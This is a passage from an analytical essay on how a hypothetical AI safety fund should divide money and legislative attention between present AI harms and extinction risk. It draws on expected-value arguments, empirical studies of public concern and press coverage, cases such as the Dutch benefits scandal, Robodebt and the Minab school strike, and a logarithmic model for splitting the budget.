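Wilkinson replies to Monton that countless people make moral decisions, so some of their long shots will succeed even if all of one person's fail. This is less convincing for extinction, because everyone who tries to prevent it is betting on the same event. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive, partly because some of the principles used to support fanaticism contradict one another.

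### Why the objection weakens at a few per cent

The board doesn't have to settle that debate if the risk is not tiny. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers the comparison with Pascal's wager by citing the median answer of 5% from the survey of AI researchers and saying that such probabilities "are not Pascal's wager territory". A 5% chance is 500 trillion times the one Pascal gave the mugger. Even the board's lowest figure, 1 in 2,000 over ten years, is five times Buffon's threshold.

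The reply depends on risk estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy. Someone with good reasons to put the risk at 1 in a trillion can still object that the case for acting depends on a tiny chance, but they would need to be extremely confident in those reasons.

A board member who takes the risk of extinction seriously could still raise the objection. To match Option A, Option B needs to lower that risk by only 1 in 40 million, a change far below Buffon's threshold, so the board member could ignore the difference that any one grant makes.

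Kosonen answers with an example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and people have many cheap defences, each of which will probably fail. Suppose there are 100,000 defences, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each defence would launch none of them, although launching them all would give a better than 99% chance of success.

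A reader commenting on the summary objects that donors control only their own money, so they have no reason to care what everyone could achieve together. The objection is fair for a private donor, but a legislature can approve a whole programme of grants and judge its combined effect.

### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) wants a basic rule of safety to have a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation". The rule is that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

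Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned managers about them six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, but after a NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?", they overruled their engineers.

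NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on a space shuttle flight. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times, but that record could not show who was right, because even with a 1 in 100 risk per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 79%.

Price bases his threshold for AI risk on commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident in 10 million flights. He calls this rate a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

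The bar needs a unit of time, because a flight ends after a few hours and the risk from AI continues. If the bar applies to each year, the board's lowest estimate is about 500 times too high. The rule also doesn't settle how much lower the bar should be when more people could die. The world's population is 40 million times as large as a planeload of 200 people, so lowering the bar in proportion would put it at 1 in 400 trillion, which almost no new technology could meet.

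Price also argues that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms examine many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be so harmful that anyone who wants to set one aside needs an exceptionally strong argument and should estimate the chance of being wrong. He accuses the editors of *Nature* of ignoring this in their 2023 editorial.

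But false alarms also use up resources. An emergency room can examine healthy people only while it has enough beds, and if the fund spends money on a false alarm, it has less for victims of deepfake fraud. Price accepts that resources are limited and wants the same community to study both kinds of risk. His argument is a good reason not to dismiss existential risk altogether, but a much weaker reason to fund any particular project, because its backers still have to show that it would work.

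### Precautionary rules

Price's rule still needs at least a rough probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. Precautionary rules are meant to work with less information about probabilities. A simple one would ban any activity that might cause a catastrophe until somebody shows that it is safe. Bengio writes that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it could apply the precautionary principle and avoid every experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI of human-level ability.

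The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that every option carries risks, so a strong precautionary rule forbids action, inaction and everything in between. Suppose a government is considering a five-year ban on training more capable AI models. The rule forbids continued training, which might cause a catastrophe, but it also forbids the ban, which might delay a medicine that would have saved a million people. Sunstein thinks such rules seem to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

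When nobody can estimate a catastrophe's probability, Sunstein supports the narrower rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, while paying attention to the cost. The rule could favour banning a dangerous experiment. It doesn't help the board choose between Options A and B, because everyone could still die whichever option the board funds.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution by adding two requirements. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a measure must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the measures that pass this test. If the rule covers any threat to a million lives, the five-year ban fails the consistency test because delaying medicine also threatens that many lives. If the rule covers only extinction, the ban may pass, unless it would make extinction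 more likely by giving a careless country the lead. If testing models before release would protect people just as well, efficiency favours testing.

Steel's version avoids the paralysis that Sunstein describes. But someone still has to decide how serious a harm must be, and how much evidence is enough, before the rule applies. A legislature that adopts the rule will therefore still have many of the arguments about likelihood that it hoped to avoid.

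### How much the future adds

The sums so far have counted only people alive today. Some philosophers also count everyone who might live later, perhaps over millions of years, and conclude that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or injustice. Thorstad shows that a high risk of extinction doesn't establish this conclusion and can even count against it.

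His simplest model assumes that every century is worth the same amount, v, if humanity survives it, and has the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity is sure to survive this century, the expected value rises to v/r. Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r, so it gains:

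f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk gains half a century's value whatever r is, because a higher risk also shortens the future being protected. If r is 20%, halving this century's risk removes ten percentage points and protects a future worth five centuries on average. If r is 2%, it removes only one percentage point, but the future is worth 50 centuries. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century's value.

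That is still a great deal. If the world has 11 billion people who each live for 80 years, as Kosonen assumes, a century contains nearly 14 billion lifetimes. If each prevented death counts as one lifetime, Option B needs to remove only one 69-millionth of this century's risk to match Option A. Thorstad's model undermines the claim that extinction outweighs everything else, but it doesn't show that present harms should come first.

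Different assumptions can overturn his result. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% when that risk is 20%.

| Assumption | Gain, in centuries of present value |
|---|---|
| Constant value and constant risk | 0.1 |
| The Nth century is worth N times as much as this one | 0.5 |
| The Nth century is worth N² times as much | 4.5 |
| The action cuts the risk in every century by 10% | 0.56 |
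| Risk falls to 0.1% a century after two centuries | 16 |
| Risk falls to 0.1% a century after ten centuries | 2.8 |
| Risk falls to 0.1% a century after fifty centuries | 0.1 |

The largest gain comes from what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon become very low. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should put great effort into surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die during the year and would do better to spend the remaining days happily.

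Thorstad doubts that the perils will end soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, they will spend more on safety and reduce the risk. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology, not from consumption as in Aschenbrenner's model, and that countries underfund safety because much of the benefit goes to others. But he leaves out a possibility that matters a great deal to a fund concerned with AI, which is that AI itself would end the perilous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks.

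Uncertainty about later risks also weakens Thorstad's conclusion. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. A 10% cut in this century's risk then adds about 2.1 centuries on average, 21 times as much as in the simple model. A board that counts future people therefore has to judge how likely the risk is to fall, which may matter more than how large it is today.

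### Claims that sums leave out

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still object to adding up tiny benefits across billions of people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that we should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people object as individuals, so we can't simply add their complaints together.

If the board funds Option B, each of the 200 people can complain that it let them die, whereas if it funds Option A, each of the eight billion can complain only that it left their chance of dying 1 in 40 million higher. Taken one at a time, the complaints of the 200 are much stronger. They would be stronger even if Option B lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000 and so prevented eight million deaths on average.

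Some victims are owed compensation because they were wronged. For example, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded money from families, so the state owes them compensation. It can't refuse to pay just because the money would do more good elsewhere.

One reply is that the people who would die in a catastrophe are individuals too, and each would lose as much as a patient killed by faulty software. We can't name them because the catastrophe hasn't happened, but the 200 people in Option A may be equally anonymous, since nobody knows in advance which patients the software would have killed. A special duty to identifiable people therefore covers someone who is already ill or falsely accused, but not everyone that work on present harms would protect.

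Always putting identifiable people first could also leave everyone worse off. Suppose a town of 100,000 people can spend its yearly safety budget either on rescuing one person in danger or on road repairs that prevent five deaths. Before anyone knows who will need rescuing, the rescue policy lowers each resident's chance of dying that year by 1 in 100,000, while the repairs lower it by 1 in 20,000. Every resident, including the one who later needs rescuing, would have good reason to reject the rescue policy in advance.

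Given this reply, the state still owes the people it has wronged. It could pay them from the budget of the agency responsible, so that the fund's board does not have to weigh the debt against the risk of a catastrophe.

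## Testing whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms

Step 5 of the argument depends on the distraction claim, which is about cause and effect. It implies that present harms would get more attention or money if people worried less about extinction. The editors of *Nature* assumed this in 2023, and people on the other side often deny it just as confidently.

Worry about extinction could crowd out public concern about present harms, or the press coverage, legislative time or money devoted to them, and evidence about one of these doesn't settle the others. People don't have a fixed amount of worry, so someone can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of losing a job. But a committee whose ten days of hearings are already full has to drop one topic to add another. Voters could therefore care as much as ever about biased hospital software while their representatives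 never address it.

### Public concern

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

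Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as an existential threat. Others read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

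The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Study 1, February 2024 | Study 2, May 2024 | Study 3, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

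The headlines about existential risk made an AI catastrophe seem more possible. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, these headlines should also have lowered concern about immediate risks, but they mostly left it unchanged or raised it slightly. People considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold (P = 0.051). Study 3 instead found a small rise that could easily be chance.

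The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points. Based on the P-values, the true effect is probably between a fall of 0.36 and a rise of 0.05. This calculation is rough because the two studies asked the question slightly differently, but it suggests that a large effect on this rating is unlikely and a small one is possible.

The experiments have other limits. Participants read five headlines once, and even the control group had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured only the effect of adding a little more alarm. The participants came from an online panel, balanced for gender and ideology. All the fieldwork was in 2024, more than two years before Coxon's resignation post.

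Ratings are also a weak test of priorities, because a person can give two risks eight out of ten and still write to a legislator about only one. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate ones, which suggests that they were not using the scale to compare how large the harms would be. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports results only for the three ratings.

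Hoes's summary is narrower than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying the experiments show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful. It treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments did not include legislators or funders, or measure their behavior.

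### Which messages make people want to act

People can worry about a risk and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

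Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk came last, behind inequality and mental health, and were the worst or second-worst for most demographic groups. If extinction dominated the public's attention, they should have scored higher.

The method ranks themes against each other, so one of them had to come last. The result therefore doesn't show that messages about extinction have no effect, and it doesn't show whether they make the other themes less appealing. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, a small sample of what a campaigner could say. For instance, one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the overall score for mental health.

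Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and rose only in August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile, but in this case news of a present harm raised interest in regulation after warnings of extinction had failed to.

The researchers are campaigners with a stake in the answer. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand stricter rules. They advise others with the same worry to talk about jobs and children rather than extinction, hoping the resulting laws will also reduce catastrophic risks. If campaigners follow that advice, concern about extinction will bring present harms more publicity. The researchers concede that such a campaign could achieve only shallow measures, like parental controls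 for chatbots.

### Press coverage

Little of the press coverage of AI's harms between January 2022 and October 2024 was about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described at least one negative impact of AI. Of these, 50.6% covered societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and 7.2% covered existential risks. An article could count in more than one category.

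Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on a present harm, the loss would have been about 7% of the coverage. But environmental damage appeared in only 1.9% of articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk, so someone concerned mainly about data centres' water and electricity use has more reason to complain than someone concerned about better-covered present harms.

These figures are approximate. The language model GPT-4o sorted the articles, and the researchers checked 1,060 of its decisions and found about 15% plainly wrong. They also had to leave out most articles behind paywalls. An average over almost three years can hide a few weeks in which extinction filled the front pages, and counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item inside the paper.

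*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted articles from six countries by the type of AI risk they covered. In American outlets, 37% of articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, while 20% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The second category includes ordinary unreliability as well as extinction, so the share for extinction alone must be lower. Within that category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on systems that don't work properly. A reader's impression of how much the press covers extinction may therefore depend on which newspaper they read.

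Both samples end in October 2024, so they can't show whether the complaint was true when Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made it again in November 2026. Mollick agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse, but in an interview with Mills (2026), published as *Wharton's Mollick*, he says the focus on existential risk is "stealing all the attention". He wants more discussion of how employers could use AI to support workers instead of replacing them, and of what AI is doing to schools and health care.

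Mollick gives no figures, but the timing makes his complaint more plausible than it would have been in 2024. Coxon had resigned eight weeks earlier, and weeks of headlines about insiders who expect to die are much stronger exposure than the five headlines Hoes and Gilardi's participants read. Only a count of that autumn's coverage could show whether Mollick is right.

### Legislative time

Concern about extinction crowding out present harms is most plausible in a legislature, where time is limited. Richards and colleagues worry that the threat of extinction by AI will displace problems such as climate change. They explain that institutions have finite attention and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so one alarming topic could fill an agenda without anyone deciding that it should. Companies might also welcome this, because an executive who testifies about a future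 superintelligence spends less time answering questions about a product that is hurting people now.

Swoboda and colleagues examine this argument by listing the effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction, such as letting technology executives dominate policy debates and leading politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts to address present harms.

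They conclude that executives do have a lot of influence, but that executives in the tobacco and energy industries did too, and used it to play down risks. AI executives' influence is more simply explained by their wealth and power. Among politicians, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024, the same year he vetoed SB 1047. That example is dated now that California has SB 53, but a governor signing laws on both subjects is not evidence that one excludes the other.

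The researchers accept that some distraction is possible. A legislature that worries mainly about bias might require companies to clean up their training data, which could do little to prevent extinction, so legislators may have to choose which concern a clause in a bill addresses. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on existential risk and so has an interest in rejecting the distraction claim. Readers can check the researchers' reasoning, but the researchers chose the examples.

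The evidence on policy comes partly from a 2023 review by Grunewald, which is now mainly of historical interest. President Biden's executive order on AI came out five months after the extinction statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 better fits the claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms, because three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already handling present harms. President Trump has since rescinded Biden's order.

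More recently, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed all 18 reports that AI committees in American states had published. Eleven of the reports (61%) raised discrimination or toxic content, and 44% raised misinformation. Fewer than one in five mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None discussed the risk that AI systems might pursue goals of their own, although 48% of the research papers used for comparison did.

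The reports never mention the possibility of a rogue superintelligence, so fear of one can hardly have crowded out present harms. Yet the reports did not cover present harms thoroughly. The committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and they named no risks in agriculture. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

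Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The largest group of witnesses came from the technology industry. They spoke of AI curing cancer and solving climate change, usually as a future possibility, and senators then repeated these hopes with fewer qualifications. Leach argues that the promised benefits made current harms, such as automated scams against older people, seem worth accepting.

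This is good evidence that the industry influences what legislators talk about, but it supports a different claim from the one in step 5. In Leach's account, optimism about AI, not fear of extinction, crowded out present harms, and it crowded out concern about extinction too. Senators and witnesses treated the technology as unstoppable, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, dismissed the idea of a pause because he didn't think it would happen.

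Leach looked for themes in the testimony but did not time them, so the study can't show how many of the 15 hours went to each subject. Two of the six hearings, on journalism and election deepfakes, dealt with present harms.

### Money

The evidence on money is older, and there is less of it. Grunewald looked at grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying by when.

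These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, at least for 2023. They don't rule out a slower effect, because foundations take months to approve a grant and longer to change their priorities. Funding might also have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction.

Critics also say that talk of extinction attracts investors by making AI seem powerful. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT better explains this growth, and also explains why more people began to worry about extinction. In any case, investors would not otherwise have spent this money on legal aid.

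The hypothetical fund has a fixed budget, so money spent on shutdown tests can't be spent on people whom automated systems have wrongly accused. But concern about extinction has left those people with less only if the legislature would have provided more for them without that concern.

Suppose the board gives $70 million to work on present harms and $30 million to work on the larger risks. If the legislature would otherwise have created a fund of only $60 million, all for present harms, then alarm about extinction has increased funding for that work by $10 million. If it would have created the same $100 million fund and spent everything on present harms, alarm about extinction has reduced that funding by $30 million. The board's accounts would be identical in both cases, so a critic can't use the $30 million alone to show that work on present harms lost money.

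### What data would settle the matter

A useful test has to estimate how much attention present harms would have received without the concern about extinction. One way is to compare two similar legislatures, only the first of which opens an inquiry into extinction. Suppose both spent 100 hours on present harms the year before. In the year of the inquiry, the first spends 90 hours on them and the second spends 120. If the first would otherwise also have spent 120, the inquiry reduced its time on present harms by 30 hours, not 10. If the second had spent only 80, the same comparison would suggest that the inquiry increased the first legislature's time on present harms by 10 hours.

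Coxon's resignation offers another test because it produced a surge of interest on a known date. Researchers could compare the months before and after 8 September 2026, provided they account for other events, such as California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November.

| What might lose out | Data to collect | Sign of crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Repeated surveys of the same people, who must rank risks or divide a budget between them | Those who saw the most coverage of extinction move present harms down |
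| Press coverage | Weekly counts of articles, with their length and position | Stories on present harms fall below their earlier trend, and stories on other subjects don't |
| Legislative time | Hours of hearings, staff assignments and the progress of bills | Bills on present harms stall more often where legislators take up extinction |
| Money | Grants awarded and refused, with the total each funder had available | Funders who take up extinction cut present harms more than similar funders who don't |

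The invented board could collect some of this itself. Whenever it turns down a sound application for work on present harms, it could record which grant it funded instead. It could also ask legislators, before they vote on the next budget, how much they would give the fund if it supported only work on present harms.

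## Dividing money, law and attention between the two

Step 4 of the argument for putting present harms first is that they are certain. The hypothetical board has asked hard questions about the evidence for the larger risks, their probability and what a grant would achieve. To divide its $100 million fairly, it has to ask the same questions about harms that have already happened.

### Measuring harms that have already happened

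For each present harm, the board needs to know how many people it hurts and how badly, how much of the damage would have happened without AI, and how much a grant would prevent, though the answers are often less certain than they look.

In 2019 the Dutch childcare benefits scandal seemed to involve about 300 families. By early 2021 the usual estimate was 26,000 parents. Nearly 70,000 eventually applied for compensation, and the authorities have accepted about 40,000 of them as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum bill is about €1.2 billion, not counting the harm that years of debt did to the families.

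AI's share of the blame is harder to determine. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of error, counted foreign nationality against applicants and sent the highest-scoring applications to officials. But those officials applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family its whole allowance, and many parents came under suspicion because of an investigation into their childcare agency. A better model would have led to fewer false accusations without reducing what each accused family had to repay. An audit of the software would therefore have prevented only part of the harm.

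The total also depends on what counts as AI. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income across every fortnight and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits office. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to owe money. The government unlawfully demanded more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but a board that counts it as AI adds more than ten times as many victims as the Dutch scandal.

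Incident databases collect news reports of harm from AI, which makes them useful for finding cases but unreliable for counting them. If a computer wrongly rejects someone's loan application, that person may never learn why, and newspapers are unlikely to report it. The databases also don't record how often AI systems work without hurting anyone, so a rising number of incidents could reflect wider use or closer reporting.

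### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and that a UN-backed mission counted 157, including 123 children. The missile was a Tomahawk, which only the United States was firing in that war.

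Few harms linked to AI have such a precise death toll, but AI's role in this one is disputed. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir targeting software that also uses Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people for the strike. The site was probably on a list of fixed targets that analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed or failed to record the school's new walls and separate entrance. Albergotti thinks AI might have prevented the strike, because even a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

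A later account, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), gives AI a larger role. It summarises Bloomberg's reporting on a Pentagon investigation. Officials familiar with the findings said that some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

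In both accounts, the record was out of date. They differ over whether people with more time and less software would have caught the mistake. The later account is probably better evidence because it draws on an investigation, but it comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic does not know what role Claude played, because the company can't see exactly how the military used its models.

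The databases are inconsistent too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and labels news reports, and it has at least three entries on this strike. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) lists over 175 deaths and is labelled an incident. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) lists 165 to 180 deaths but is labelled only a hazard, meaning that harm could happen but has not. The software seems to have based that label on an article about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) is again labelled an incident, "despite uncertainty about the exact use" of Claude.

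Adding up the deaths in the first two entries gives at least 340, more than twice the real toll. *Incident 1492* in the AI Incident Database, a separate project, is worded more carefully, describing the targeting system as "purportedly" AI-enabled. But software also classified the cause of that incident and labeled it "AI".

The board can treat this uncertainty as it would a future risk. If there is a 10% chance that the strike would not have happened without AI, AI's expected share of the 157 deaths is about 16. If the chance is 80%, the share is about 126. Step 4 is therefore weaker than it sounds, because AI's responsibility for the deaths is uncertain even though the deaths themselves are certain.

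A government can act before it settles who or what is to blame. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that militaries rarely ask for AI tools designed to prevent them. Checking every target against recent satellite images would help whichever account is right.

### Why the next dollar matters more than the total

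Even if the board knew the exact size of every harm, it would not know where to send its money, because a vast problem may have no solution that anyone can buy, while a smaller one may be cheap to fix.

The bias in the American health-care program that used past spending to measure patients' needs was a large problem with a cheap partial fix. Ziad Obermeyer and a few colleagues, who exposed the bias in 2019, estimated that hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to make the program predict health as well as cost, their measure of bias fell by 84%. By contrast, $50 million for research on controlling a superintelligence would achieve nothing if no applicant had a workable idea, however terrible the loss of control would be.

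Each extra dollar given to a cause also tends to do less good than the one before. A sensible legal aid charity spends its first $10 million on families about to lose their homes, and only later takes on smaller disputes. The value of a grant therefore depends heavily on what other funders already pay for. Loi and colleagues complain that long-term risks receive outsized resources and point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, has directed to alignment research. If the best projects on long-term risks already have money, the fund's next dollar may do more good if spent on present harms.

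The total alone can't establish this, because a comparison of charitable grants leaves out the money governments already spend on present harms through courts, regulators and ombudsmen. It would be more useful to ask each applicant what they would do with another $1 million and who else would pay for it.

### Working out the split

One common model of diminishing returns assumes that every doubling of the money does the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. Logarithms have this property. If the board spends x million dollars on present harms and the rest on the larger risks, the total benefit is:

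a × ln(x) + b × ln(100 − x)

The weights a and b represent how much good a doubling does on each side. They should reflect the probability of each harm, its size and how far grants reduce it, as in the break-even calculation. Another $1 million does about a/x units of good if it goes to present harms and about b/(100 − x) if it goes to the larger risks. Whenever one of these is higher, the board can do better by moving money towards it, so the best split makes them equal:

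x = 100 × a/(a + b)

Suppose the board thinks that doubling the money for present harms would do three times as much good as doubling the money for the larger risks. Weighting the two 3 to 1 gives $75 million to present harms and $25 million to the larger risks. At an even split, another $1 million would do about 0.06 units of good if spent on present harms, but only about 0.02 if spent on the larger risks. At $75 million and $25 million, it would do about 0.04 units of good in either area.

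In practice the members will disagree about the weights. Suppose the board considers two views equally likely to be right. Under the first, present harms and the larger risks are weighted 9 to 1, so the board would spend $90 million on present harms. Under the second, they are weighted 1 to 3, so it would spend $25 million. Averaging the two amounts gives $57.5 million for present harms and leaves $42.5 million for the larger risks.

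The table shows how much each split would lose if one of the views turned out to be right. A loss of 23% means that the board could have done as well with 23% less money if it had divided the money correctly.

| Present harms / larger risks | Loss if 9 to 1 is right | Loss if 1 to 3 is right |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million / $10 million | None | 70% |
| $57.5 million / $42.5 million | 23% | 20% |
| $25 million / $75 million | 61% | None |

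The compromise is never the best choice but avoids the largest losses. (The last split would also need more applications, because the fund has received only $60 million worth for the larger risks.)

The calculation scaled each view's weights to add up to one before averaging them, a choice that gives both views the same influence. If the board averaged the raw weights instead, the ratio would be 5 to 2 in favor of present harms, which would receive $71 million. If it fixed the weight of present harms at 1 in both views, they would receive only $39 million. All three calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about how much is at stake under each view. Equal influence is a reasonable default for a divided board, though a member who thinks far more is at stake under one view can fairly object.

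The logarithmic model also gives both sides some money in every case, because it assigns enormous value to the first few dollars each side receives. A board that uses it has assumed that both sides deserve some money, so it can't cite the result as proof that they do.

### When to give everything to one side

The board should spend all its money on one field if returns don't diminish over the amount it can spend. If every dollar for present harms did three units of good and every dollar for the larger risks did one, the split of $75 million for present harms and $25 million for the larger risks would do 250 million units of good, while spending everything on present harms would do 300 million. Small donors are often in this position. Someone with $10,000 will not use up the best opportunities in either field, and should usually give it all to whichever seems better.

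Some projects achieve nothing until they are complete. If a network for detecting new viruses needs $40 million to cover enough airports, a $25 million grant would be wasted, so the board should fund all of it or none. The board can also justify spending the whole budget on one side for a few months during an emergency, or in a year when the other side has no sound applications.

None of these conditions applies to the invented fund this year. Both sides have sound applications, and legal aid and audits can grow gradually. The member who proposed giving present harms strict priority would have to show that the last dollar spent on those harms still does more good than the first dollar spent on the larger risks.

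### Dividing law and attention

Laws are harder to divide than money, because a law either allows a company to release a model or forbids it. But a legislature can respond differently to different risks instead of ranking them. Corporate risk managers usually consider four responses to a hazard: tolerating it, reducing it, transferring its cost to someone else, or ending the activity that causes it.

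A legislature could ban stopping people's benefits on the basis of an automated score. It could transfer the cost of deepfake fraud from victims to banks, and reduce the risk of an engineered virus by requiring suppliers to screen DNA orders. It might tolerate the risk from a type of AI system that nobody yet knows how to build, provided it sets a date to review that decision. It can tolerate a risk for a year without calling it imaginary.

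Committee time can be divided more like money, since members usually learn more from the first day of hearings on a subject than from the fifth. Political opportunities are less predictable. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that legislators ask advocates what evidence would change their minds, and whether they expect it before the chance to act has passed. If a scandal over automated benefits decisions creates such a chance, a single bill could give victims a right of appeal and require developers to report agents that escape their controls.

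### Measures that serve both aims

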